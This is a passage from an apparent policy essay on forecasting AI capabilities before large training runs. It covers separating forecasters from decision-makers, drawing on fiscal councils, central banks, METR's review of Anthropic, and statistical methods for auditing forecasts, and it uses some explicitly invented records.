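Anthropic has made a broader public prediction that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for this but wishes the prediction were more precise and included intermediate predictions. Its author had to supply a definition of powerful AI before estimating the chance of it arriving by then at about 6 per cent. Anthropic and its critics could use different definitions next year and disagree about whether the prediction came true.

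### How wide a developer's range should be

The median forecast in the 2025 survey had a root mean squared error of 12 points on the four benchmarks scored in percentages, which is a rough guide to the size of errors about a year ahead. The invented record for cyberattack capability used a standard deviation of 11 points for a test five months away, which looks reasonable by comparison. But the score on the survey's only hacking benchmark was 20 points above the forecast. With an error that large, the invented model would score 74 per cent instead of the forecast 54, passing the higher threshold of 70 that, according to the record, it had only a 7 per cent chance of reaching.

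A developer could allow for this by widening only the upper half of its range. If it keeps the median at 54 and the standard deviation below it at 11, but uses 16 above it, the 80 per cent range changes from 40–68 to about 40–75, and the chance of reaching the higher threshold rises from 7 to 16 per cent. The standard deviation of 16 is a judgement, because four benchmarks are too few to establish a typical error, and the developer should replace it once it has its own forecasting record. Raising the median as well would be harder to justify, since the forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high.

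Agreement among forecasters is a poor guide to how uncertain an outcome is. After learning the result of the laboratory trial, a panel predicted the result if Active Site repeated it in 2026 with newer models. The middle half of their forecasts for the AI group's success rate lay between 6 and 7.5 per cent. In a group of about 77 people, one more success raises the rate by 1.3 points, so luck alone could easily push it outside that band. The panel members agreed on the most likely result, but this does not show that any of them thought other results unlikely. A developer should therefore ask each panellist for a range as well as a best guess.

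Forecasts of dates need a similar margin. If a hacking trend reaches a capability threshold in December, a model as far ahead of the trend as Mythos Preview would cross it in May. If the model's lead were at the top of Epoch AI's interval, it would have crossed the threshold the previous November. Future errors can also be larger than past ones. A range based on OpenAI's steady progress before 2026 would have been far too narrow once its models' loss began to fall several times faster.

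## Separating forecasters from the people who decide

Even with a good method and a suitably wide range, a forecast can mislead if the people who want the training run can change the numbers. In the invented record for cyberattack capability, the forecasters added 6 points by judgement and put the overall chance of crossing the higher threshold at 11 per cent. Suppose the developer's rules delay any run with a chance of 10 per cent or more. Cutting the adjustment from 6 points to 5 would bring the chance to just under 10 per cent, and the run could start on time.

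The test result would not reveal such a change, because the forecast has a standard deviation of 11 points. If the forecasts were 5 points too low on average, a reviewer would need about 20 of them to distinguish that bias from chance. OpenAI's loss record covers only 13 models in about four years. A developer therefore has to protect the forecast from pressure at the start, because later checks will catch only large or long-lasting distortions.

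### How ownership distorts a forecast

People can distort a forecast without lying. A manager who has spent a year preparing a training run will tend to find reassuring evidence more convincing. When the physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

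The same accident shows how pressure can change a recommendation. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in cold weather. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers were still opposed.

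An AI company might overstate a model's general ability in its forecasts, because a high forecast helps the staff who are raising money. It might also understate the model's hacking skill, because a high forecast of that could delay the training run.

Leaders may also make a decision first and then want a forecast that justifies it. The best evidence of this comes from government budgets.

### Budget forecasts and fiscal councils

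A finance ministry that forecasts fast growth can also forecast high tax revenue, which lets it promise more spending without appearing to break its borrowing limits. Jeffrey Frankel (2011), an economist at Harvard, studied official forecasts from 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*. On average, governments' forecasts of their budget balance were too optimistic by 0.2 per cent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 per cent two years ahead and 1.5 per cent three years ahead. The bias was larger in economic booms.

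Rules can make optimistic bias in forecasts worse. Eurozone countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. Frankel and Jesse Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone*, found that governments over the limit tended to issue especially optimistic forecasts, which let them appear to be returning to the limit without raising taxes or cutting spending. A safety commitment that depends on a developer's own forecast creates a similar temptation to skew the forecast.

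Frankel thought Chile had found a way to avoid the bias. The government sets its budget using estimates of the economy's trend output and the long-term price of copper, a major source of revenue. Panels of independent experts supply these estimates, so a minister cannot justify more spending by predicting a copper boom.

Other countries have set up fiscal councils, independent public bodies that assess or produce budget forecasts. Britain created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010. Until then the Treasury produced the official forecasts, and the chancellor, who heads the department, had the final say. The OBR now produces them and has a legal right to the government information it reasonably needs. The government may disagree with a forecast but is expected to explain why to Parliament. The OBR also publishes a log of its substantive contacts with ministers and their advisers.

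In September 2022 a new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. The price of government debt fell sharply, and the Bank of England had to intervene to stabilise the market. A 2024 law requires the Treasury to obtain an OBR assessment before announcing major tax or spending measures, and lets the OBR produce one if the Treasury does not ask.

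Cross-country studies suggest that independence helps. Frankel and Schreger found less bias in eurozone countries where an independent institution produced budget forecasts. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) linked fiscal councils to more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. This does not prove that the councils caused the improvement, because governments that want honest forecasts are also more likely to set up councils. But the bias was largest where governments had most to gain from it, which is hard to explain as ordinary error.

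Independence can remove a motive for bias, but independent forecasters can still be wrong about how the economy, or an AI model, will develop. For years after 2010, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility repeatedly expected productivity growth to recover and then had to lower its forecasts, even though it had no political reason to be optimistic.

### Staff and committee forecasts at central banks

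A central bank's committee has a less obvious reason to bias its forecast than a finance minister does, but it still has to defend its decisions. The Bank of England used to present its forecast as the committee's "best collective judgement", so the committee had to use the same forecast to make its decision and then to explain it to the public. In the 2024 collection of responses to Bernanke's review, the economist Helen Thomas argued that the forecast could not be both "input and joint product". Jack Meaning, of Barclays, thought the cleanest solution was to give staff ownership of the forecast. DeAnne Julius, a former member of the committee, added that this would free up members' time and broaden the debate at their meetings.

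The Bank of England explains that, under the new arrangement, staff propose the forecast and a majority of the committee has to agree that it is a reasonable baseline. Members have less reason to bargain over every figure, because they can accept a baseline and still expect something different. But the staff are not fully independent, because they need the committee's approval and may avoid numbers they think it will reject.

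The US Federal Reserve separates forecasters from decision-makers more clearly. It keeps its staff's forecast confidential for about five years, but four times a year it immediately publishes committee members' individual projections, without names. At the European Central Bank, staff produce the published projections, and staff from the national central banks join them twice a year. Coroneo cites Bernanke's finding that policymakers at comparable central banks are generally less involved in building the forecast than those at the Bank of England were.

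| Institution | Who prepares the forecast | What leaders can do if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, old arrangement | Staff and committee together | Change the forecast |
| Bank of England, new arrangement | Staff propose it | Withhold the majority it needs, or accept it and vote on a different view |
| Federal Reserve | Staff | Submit their own projections |
| European Central Bank | Staff | Make decisions on a different view |
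| Office for Budget Responsibility | Independent public body | Explain the disagreement to Parliament |

The Fed's arrangement lets researchers compare the two sets of forecasts. Christina Romer and David Romer (2008) did this in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, named after the Fed's interest rate committee. They looked for the most accurate way to combine the forecasts:

combined forecast = w × committee forecast + (1 − w) × staff forecast

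For inflation and unemployment, the best value of w was close to zero. The committee members had seen the staff forecast before making their own, yet their changes added essentially no accuracy. The result for growth was less clear. The differences between the forecasts helped predict unusual interest rate decisions, which suggests members acted on their own numbers.

Separating staff from the committee would probably not have prevented the Bank of England's errors after 2021. An anonymous economist quoted in the introduction to the 2024 collection said that the committee's judgements about the economy would have driven its decisions however it presented its forecasts. The Bank's staff might well have made the same judgements.

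### When leaders need a different number

Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent (2012) replied to the Romers in *A Defense of the FOMC*. They argued that committee members know the staff's model may be wrong, so they describe a bad case rather than the most likely outcome, and choose a policy that would work tolerably well even then. If so, it would be a mistake to compare the two forecasts for accuracy. In Coroneo's summary, Ellison and Sargent hold that policymakers' forecasts have more strategic and policy content than those of staff.

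The argument is reasonable, but a committee can publish a bad-case forecast alongside the main one, as long as readers know which is which. The two forecasts have different uses, and a simple calculation shows how much they can differ.

Suppose that preparing for too weak a model costs a developer u for every point by which it underestimates the score, and preparing for too strong a model costs o for every point by which it overestimates it. The developer minimises its expected cost by preparing for the score x at which

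P(result ≤ x) = u / (u + o)

If underestimating and overestimating are equally bad, the right-hand side is 0.5 and x is the median. If underestimating is four times as bad, the right-hand side is 0.8, so the developer should prepare for a score that the model has only a 20 per cent chance of exceeding. In the invented record, the overall forecast has a median of 56 and a standard deviation of about 11.5, so the security team should prepare for a score of about 66.

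The forecast of 56 and the planning figure of 66 are both correct for their purposes. If the developer recorded only the 66, results would usually come in lower and its forecasters would look biased. Recording only the 56 could leave its security team underprepared. Its leaders should therefore be free to choose a planning figure, provided that they label it as one and do not change the forecast.

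### Who estimates capabilities at AI companies now

Developers mostly rely on their own employees to judge what their models can do. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework does not give the group a separate forecasting role.

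In 2025, Anthropic's scaling policy left the main decisions about safeguards to the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy. The current officer, Sam McCandlish, also co-founded the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, provides some outside oversight. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the trust could request an external review of the company's August risk report but had not yet done so.

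Anthropic forecasts its future models. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the company gave it "forecasts of a future model's metrics", along with training data and interviews. For its 1 September assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) also interviewed a member of Anthropic's "AI R&D Intel team". Neither account explains whether the forecasters reported to the people who would decide on the training run.

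The August risk report shows why it matters who controls the final wording. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was.

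Anthropic has also tried separating authors from reviewers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a report on the risk of misaligned behaviour by the company's models, along with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and an outside review by METR. The table of contents of Anthropic's August 2026 report also lists a review by Claude. Employees and Claude can find mistakes in an argument, but they are not independent of the company.

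### A design for developers

The design proposed below borrows from fiscal councils and central banks. Nobody has tested it as a whole at an AI company.

A developer would assign forecasting to a small team that has no part in deciding whether to train or release the model. The team's head would report to a board committee of directors who do not work for the company. Only that committee could appoint or dismiss the head and set the team's budget. The Bank of England's Independent Evaluation Office has a similar reporting line. These directors would still care about the company's commercial success, so an outside evaluator or regulator should receive a copy of each forecast.

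The forecasters' pay should not depend on launch dates, revenue or test scores. Shares are harder to deal with, because AI companies often pay staff partly in them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says outside evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The same reasoning applies to internal forecasters, whom a developer could pay in cash instead. The developer should also protect their careers, since a forecaster who hopes to join the training team next year may not want to delay that team's biggest project. Bonuses for accuracy would mostly reward luck, because there are only one or two large runs a year.

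Independent forecasters are useful only if they know what the developer is planning. They would need to know the planned amount of computation, the results of small experimental models and the post-training plan, and they would need access to unreleased models. They should also learn of any change to the plan as soon as the training team does. As at the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, the rules should give forecasters a right to this information, and the forecasters should keep a log of executives' requests to change their work.

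Each forecaster should be able to record a number that differs from the agreed forecast, along with their reasons, and the board would see these dissents in full. An agreed forecast of 11 per cent could hide that one person thought the chance was 40 per cent, perhaps because only that person had noticed something in the training plan. If Thiokol's engineers had had the right to send their objections directly to the people deciding on the launch, those people would at least have known about the disagreement.

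Leaders could reject the forecast but not edit it. In the invented record, the forecasters finalise their numbers on 8 January and training starts on 18 January. During those ten days, the chief executive could point out factual errors, such as the wrong amount of computation, and the forecasters would correct them in a dated entry. If the chief executive still thought the chance of crossing the higher threshold was 5 per cent instead of 11, the lower estimate and the reasons for it would go into the record beside the forecasters' own, so that reviewers could later score both.

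Rejecting a forecast should not cancel the protections that depend on it. If a company's rules require a delay when the forecast reaches 10 per cent, the chief executive's own estimate of 5 per cent should not be enough to avoid it. The board could waive the delay but would have to record the waiver. A developer also needs a rule that no large training run can start without a forecast on file. Otherwise, its leaders could avoid an unwelcome forecast by not asking for one, as Kwarteng did.

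### What separation costs

The people carrying out a training run usually know the most about it. They may know that a new method worked surprisingly well last week, or that a dataset has problems nobody has written down. A separate team could miss these things and forecast less accurately, even if it was less biased. The Federal Reserve's advantage over private forecasters came partly from knowing its own intentions, and a developer would want to keep the same advantage.

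As a compromise, the training team could submit its own estimate before it sees the forecasters' number. The forecasters could then use the estimate without having to adopt it. After several runs, the developer could repeat the Romers' calculation to see how much weight to give each team's forecast, though a precise answer would require many more results than most developers have.

Separation also means that more people know about a secret project. A forecast that explains why a new method should work would be valuable to competitors. A developer can limit the risk by keeping the team small and giving the board a shorter version of the forecast. But if two people leave a team of three, the company may lose both its forecasting skill and its knowledge of how earlier forecasts were made. Smaller developers might not be able to staff such a team, and could instead share a panel of outside forecasters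 bound by confidentiality agreements.

Leaders may also ignore a forecast they had no part in making. When the Bank of England gave its committee new statistical models after the 2015 evaluation, only some members found them useful. An AI company could pay for an independent forecast and then plan its security around the training team's view. Requiring leaders to respond in writing makes the forecast harder to ignore, because they at least have to read it and explain why they disagree.

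These costs are a good reason not to outsource all the forecasting, but they apply less to an internal team with its own reporting line, because it can work beside the training researchers every day. The greater danger for such a team is that it gradually comes to share the researchers' optimism, which is one reason to have outsiders check its work.

### What METR could and could not check at Anthropic

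METR's work at Anthropic is the most detailed example so far of outside researchers checking a developer's estimates of its own progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. METR's researchers held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and AI use.

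METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models that existed on 15 July was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for faster AI research by then. Both can be true, because a company can cross a threshold meant to warn of danger from later models while its current ones are still fairly safe. METR published these conclusions on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July. An outside review of a forecast would have to be much faster to influence a training run.

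The public evidence for the acceleration is quite weak. METR estimated that Anthropic's score on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's broader judgement that the pace of progress had roughly doubled also relied on evidence it could not publish.

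In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR had good reason to be careful, because in its early 2025 trial of AI coding tools, developers believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster when they had actually made them 19 per cent slower. Today's tools are far better, so the same result would be unlikely now, but people can still misjudge how much a tool helps them.

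Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that it had left something important out, and it listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they made the work harder to check.

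METR has worked under several sets of terms. For Mythos 5.1, it drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, and then approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only small changes in response to its comments. In the November work, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions. This arrangement is better than letting Anthropic edit the text, because readers at least know that something is missing.

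Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI laboratories. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

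However, there is evidence that METR can assess AI companies independently. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to models and free tokens. METR is funded by donations and has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest that it cannot remove. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. In May, METR (2026) published a critical review of that argument and then an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

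In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from the models covered was low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Its review of a later sabotage report seems to have been part of an exchange with the developer, since METR (2026) reviewed both a February and a March version and expected the public report to change to match the March version.

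Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. The OBR has a legal right to information and publishes the official forecast whether or not ministers like it. METR depends on Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. METR can disagree publicly, but it cannot make the company produce evidence or delay a training run. METR would be more independent if a law guaranteed its access and a third party decided which redactions were justified.

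An outside reviewer also needs specific claims to check. Ajeya Cotra of METR points out that companies do not generally make standard claims about risk that anyone can clearly verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she worries that people are planning audits before there is anything precise enough to audit. A record of forecasts would supply some of these claims. METR or another embedded evaluator could keep a sealed copy of each forecast, confirm who made it and whether an executive asked for changes, and compare it with the finished model's capabilities.

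A developer could handle the redactions by publishing them after a delay, as the Federal Reserve does, but the delay would need to be much shorter than the Fed's five years because an AI model can become outdated within months. One untested proposal is for the developer to agree to publish the forecast and the evidence behind it one year after the run. By then competitors would gain much less from the details, while outsiders could still use them to judge whether the reviewers had been right.

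## Auditing past forecasts

Outsiders learn little from an old forecast until somebody compares it with the result. Measuring the error is usually easy, but an auditor also has to judge whether the forecasters could have avoided it. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) explains how Bank of England staff approached both tasks in their January evaluation. No AI developer appears to have published a similar audit, so applying the Bank's method to training runs is still only a proposal.

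### Judging forecasts without hindsight

A plot of OpenAI's pretraining losses now shows a turning point in February 2026 that nobody could have seen in January. Comparing a January forecast with today's trend line would therefore make the forecasters look worse than they were. Abiry and colleagues avoid this problem by recalculating each comparison forecast for every past date, using only the data and conditioning assumptions available at the time. For an AI forecast, the auditor should extend the trend from the models that existed when the forecasters fixed their numbers.

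A past forecast can be audited only if the data behind it was kept. David Hendry and John Muellbauer, writing for the Economics Observatory, think it risky to run models directly on live data, because nobody can reproduce the results later. They recommend keeping dated copies. A developer should also keep dated copies of the results from its small experimental models, because it may later correct or replace those results.

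Real forecasts are also better evidence than a good fit to past data, because researchers can adjust a model to match known results but not results that do not exist yet. Bank Underground's *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England* (2024) therefore recommends such forecasts as a good way to test the model that produced them.

### Accuracy and bias

Suppose that before each of eight training runs, a developer forecast the new model's score on a hacking test. The table gives invented results in per cent, along with a comparison forecast that extends the earlier trend. Each error is the result minus the forecast, so a positive error means the model was stronger than expected.

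| Run | Forecast median | Result | Error | Trend forecast | Trend's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 28 | +6 | 18 | +10 |
| 2 | 30 | 33 | +3 | 32 | +1 |
| 3 | 34 | 49 | +15 | 30 | +19 |
| 4 | 50 | 38 | −12 | 47 | −9 |
| 5 | 46 | 55 | +9 | 41 | +14 |
| 6 | 55 | 57 | +2 | 60 | −3 |
| 7 | 58 | 75 | +17 | 55 | +20 |
| 8 | 65 | 73 | +8 | 61 | +12 |

The root mean squared error of n forecasts is

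RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

where e₁ is the error of the first forecast, and so on. The developer's squared errors add up to 852, so its root mean squared error is √(852 / 8), or 10.3 points. The trend's is 12.7.

To test for bias, the auditor divides the average error by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. Here the average error is +6 points and its standard error is 3.2, so the ratio is 1.9. Unbiased forecasters would get an average at least this far from zero about 10 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this probability a p-value and often treat anything below 0.05 as good evidence. A p-value of 0.10 is a reason to suspect bias but not strong evidence of it.

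Forecasters can also be wrong about how much models will differ from one another. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, named after the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz, tests for this and for bias together. The auditor fits a straight line to the forecasts and results:

result = a + b × forecast

For good forecasts, a should be close to 0 and b close to 1. If b were 0.5, a model that the forecasters expected to score 20 points above average would typically score only 10 points above average, so they would be exaggerating the differences between models. In the invented record, a is about 6 and b is almost exactly 1. The forecasters judged the differences well and would have done better by adding 6 points to each forecast. But the p-value for the whole test is 0.29, because the auditor has to estimate two numbers from only eight runs.

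The Bank's growth forecasts failed this test for most of the time horizons staff examined. Most of the comparison models failed it too. Abiry and colleagues think this may be because statisticians revise growth figures so often.

The auditor can use the Diebold–Mariano test, devised by Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, to check whether the developer really did better than the trend. For each run, the auditor calculates

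d = (trend's error)² − (developer's error)²

In run 3 this is 361 − 225, or 136 in the developer's favour. The average over all eight runs is 55. The standard version of the test, which assumes a large sample, gives a p-value of about 0.02. With the small-sample correction that Abiry and colleagues use, the p-value rises to 0.06. Coroneo made a similar allowance when testing the Bank's inflation forecasts over periods of 20 quarters, requiring a test statistic of 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96.

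These tests treat an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad. Coroneo also used a score that can penalise one more than the other:

penalty = e^(αx) − αx − 1

Here x is the forecast error, e is about 2.718, and α sets which direction of error gets the larger penalty. With α at 0.5, the penalty for a 2-point error is 0.72 if the forecast underestimated inflation and 0.37 if it overestimated it. For the years after 2018, the choice of score affected whether the Bank's forecasts were significantly better than simple ones.

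Coroneo also points out that forecasters who care more about one kind of error can appear biased in an ordinary test. If a developer asks for a median, the auditor should use the ordinary test. A test that penalizes the two kinds of error unequally better suits a security team's planning figure, which is meant to be on the high side.

### Whether forecasters used their information well

A forecast is efficient if nobody could have improved it with the information available at the time. Forecasters who react too slowly to news fail this standard, and this can show in their revisions, which are the changes between successive forecasts of the same result. If forecasters respond fully to each piece of news, one revision should not help predict the next.

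The economist William Nordhaus proposed testing this with an equation like

last revision = a + b₁ × previous revision + b₂ × the one before that + …

If the forecasters used their information well, b₁, b₂ and the rest should all be close to zero. Abiry and colleagues included five earlier revisions and found that the Bank's revisions to its unemployment forecasts were predictable, which fits Bernanke's warning about small adjustments.

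Suppose a developer's forecasters raise their median for a run from 40 to 44, then to 48 and then to 52 as training proceeds. In one run, they could be responding to three separate pieces of good news. If the same thing happens in most runs, they are probably revising too cautiously and should have made the first increase larger. Eight runs are too few to estimate five coefficients, so the auditor could instead count how often a revision is in the same direction as the previous one.

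The auditor can also compare forecast revisions with the final errors. If models usually score above the revised forecast after an upward revision, the forecasters are underreacting to new evidence. If models usually score below it, the forecasters are overreacting.

Forecasters can also test whether they understand how one quantity affects another. For example, Bank staff compare their inflation errors with growth forecasts made at the same time. If inflation tends to exceed the forecast when the Bank expects strong growth, the Bank may be underestimating how much growth raises prices. A developer could likewise compare errors in its hacking forecasts with its forecasts of pretraining loss. If its forecasts of hacking scores were usually too low when it expected a low loss, the developer would have underestimated how much a lower loss raises hacking scores.

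### Ranges and threshold probabilities

The auditor checks the calibration of the ranges by counting how often they contained the result. Suppose each median in the invented record came with an 80 per cent range of 14 points on either side. The range contains six of the eight results, or 75 per cent, which is close to the intended 80. Both of the other results are above the range, but a forecaster with accurate ranges would have at least two of eight results above them about 19 per cent of the time, so this could easily be luck. The auditor should still report misses above and below separately, because an unexpectedly strong model is more dangerous than an unexpectedly weak one.

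For threshold probabilities, the auditor can use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability that the model will cross the threshold, and o is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

In the invented record for cyberattack capability, the January forecast gave the model an 11 per cent chance of crossing the higher threshold, and the model crossed it. That forecast scores (0.11 − 1)², or 0.79. The March forecast of 23 per cent scores 0.59. Both scores are poor, but an event with an 11 per cent chance should happen about one time in nine, so one bad score is only weak evidence of bad forecasting.

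The Brier score encourages honesty because forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe. If the true chance is 20 per cent, a forecaster who answers 20 per cent will score 0.16 on average, and one who answers 5 per cent will score about 0.18 (lower is better). This difference is so small that the better forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 114 independent forecasts. Few developers will make that many forecasts of large runs, so an auditor can detect only gross errors in threshold probabilities.

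### Finding the causes of an error

Forecasters can miss because their assumptions changed, something unforeseeable happened, their forecasting model was faulty or they used poor judgement. The recorded result can also be wrong. Hendry and Muellbauer argue that when a central bank publishes its past forecast errors, it should separate the effects of large unexpected events, bad early data, flawed models and mistaken judgements.

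Rerunning the saved forecasting method with the actual inputs shows how much of the error came from wrong assumptions about those inputs. Abiry and colleagues could explain more than two-thirds of the largest inflation error in the Bank's August 2021 forecast this way. A developer can likewise rerun its forecast with the amount of computation actually used, but measuring the effect of other changes may require new experiments.

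In run 7 of the invented record, the model scored 75 per cent, 17 points above the forecast. This table shows how reviewers might divide up the error:

| Cause | How reviewers could check | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Rerun the saved method with the amount actually used | 3 |
| Data | Train small models on the planned data and on the data actually used | 0 |
| Algorithms | Train small models with the old and the new methods | 2 |
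| Post-training | Give copies of one small pretrained model the planned and the actual post-training | 3 |
| Elicitation | Repeat the test with the tools and number of attempts in the forecast record | 3 |
| Errors in the test | Repair faulty tasks, remove any that leaked into the training data, and score again | 2 |
| Judgement | Compare the forecast with and without the forecasters' adjustment | 1 |
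| Unexplained | Subtract everything above from the total error | 3 |

Changes to the plan, including changes to how evaluators ran the test, account for 11 of the 17 points of error. The forecasters also increased the error by lowering the method's output by a point. The remaining 3 points could come from a fault in the method or from something nobody could have foreseen.

These figures would be less exact than they look. Small models may not respond to a new method as a large one does. The order of the reruns also matters, because test scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose two equally important changes together raise a score from 50 to 88 per cent. Whichever one reviewers add first raises it by 23 points, and the other adds only 15. Reviewers could try both orders and report each change's average effect.

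Some inputs also depend on each other. The Bank raises interest rates partly because inflation is high, so the two are hard to treat as separate surprises. A developer might likewise extend post-training because early test scores were disappointing. Abiry and colleagues add that a different economic model could explain the same error differently, and suggest using several models.

Telling a faulty forecasting model from an unforeseeable event is harder. In a 2013 speech on forecast errors, Ben Broadbent, then a member of the Bank of England's interest rate committee, proposed counting something as a mistake only if people could reasonably have identified it at the time. He acknowledged that forecasters would be tempted to blame events for their own mistakes, especially on technical matters that outsiders cannot check.

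Broadbent also distinguished shocks that nobody has imagined from familiar ones, such as changes in oil supply. Forecasters cannot predict when familiar shocks will happen, but can allow for them in their ranges. A new training method could be either kind. If researchers had found a useful new method during each of the last five runs, the forecasters should have allowed for another, even though they may have had no way to know that it would be invented in March. Reviewers should then count a failure to allow for a new method's usual effect as a mistake.

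The Bank of England hopes that separating out shocks and changed assumptions will let its staff concentrate on errors that come from gaps in their models and analysis. They also plan to record and evaluate judgements more systematically. An AI developer could test its forecasters' judgement over many training runs by comparing the root mean squared error with and without their adjustments.

### The small-sample problem

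In the invented record, seven of the eight results were above the median forecast. An auditor can check how unusual this is with a sign test, which ignores the size of the errors. If the medians are right, each result is equally likely to fall above or below, as with a coin toss. There are 2⁸, or 256, equally likely patterns for eight results. One has all eight above the median, and eight have exactly seven above. The auditor would have been equally suspicious of seven or eight results below, so the p-value is

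2 × (1 + 8) / 256 ≈ 0.07

A result that falls short of the usual 0.05 significance standard is not enough to conclude that the forecasts are biased, but it is not evidence that they are unbiased either. Suppose a developer's median forecasts are so low that 75 per cent of results will exceed them in the long run. With eight runs, an auditor would detect the bias only if all eight results exceeded the forecasts, which would happen about 10 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require about 30 runs, which would take 15 years at two large runs a year.

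Broadbent used a simulation to show how many observations it can take to identify a bad forecaster. One forecaster knew exactly how much a visible cause affected the outcome, while another thought the effect was twice its true size. When the cause and random noise mattered equally, 9 or 10 observations gave a better than even chance of telling the forecasters apart. When the cause mattered half as much as the noise, that took about 30 observations, and the bad forecaster's prediction was closer to the result more than 40 per cent of the time.

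The same problem affects comparisons between real forecasters. Broadbent compared every pair among 20 organisations that had forecast British growth for 15 years. Only 10 of the 190 differences were statistically significant, about as many as one would expect if all the organisations were equally good.

A developer can get more evidence by forecasting several capabilities for each model, but the errors will probably be related. If pretraining goes unexpectedly well, the model may beat its forecasts in hacking, biology and AI research together. When m errors have the same correlation ρ with each other, they provide about as much evidence about bias as

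m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With ten capabilities and a correlation of 0.5, each model counts as about 1.8 independent forecasts. Eight models then provide the equivalent of about 15 forecasts instead of 80. Even with hundreds of capabilities, each model would never count as more than two.

The developer could also forecast results at several points during training, which would help it notice early if a run isn't going to plan. But if the model is far ahead of its forecast halfway through, it will probably still be ahead a week later, so the second error adds little new evidence about the forecasters' accuracy.

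Smaller models are more useful because a developer can train dozens of them and predict each from even smaller ones. This would be a good test of the scaling law but a weaker test of the whole forecast, since small models may not get the same post-training and may be too weak to show the dangerous skill.

Several companies could pool their forecasts, although they may make the same mistakes. Coroneo cites earlier research in which economic forecasters with different theories and methods made similar errors. Bernanke found a correlation of 0.97 between the Bank's errors and those of private forecasters. At that correlation, two sets of forecasts provide only about 2 per cent more evidence about bias than one. AI companies' errors may differ more, because the companies adopt new training methods at different times, but many rely on the same tests and similar scaling laws.

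Pooling results over a long period can also hide bias. The Bank's wage forecasts were too high before the pandemic and too low after it, so the errors partly cancel out in a long average. Abiry and colleagues therefore test for bias in a moving window of 16 quarters, and they use a stricter standard because testing many windows produces more false alarms. A developer might have only 16 large training runs in its entire history, so its auditor will often have to look at the most recent errors one by one.

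### Successive errors in the same direction

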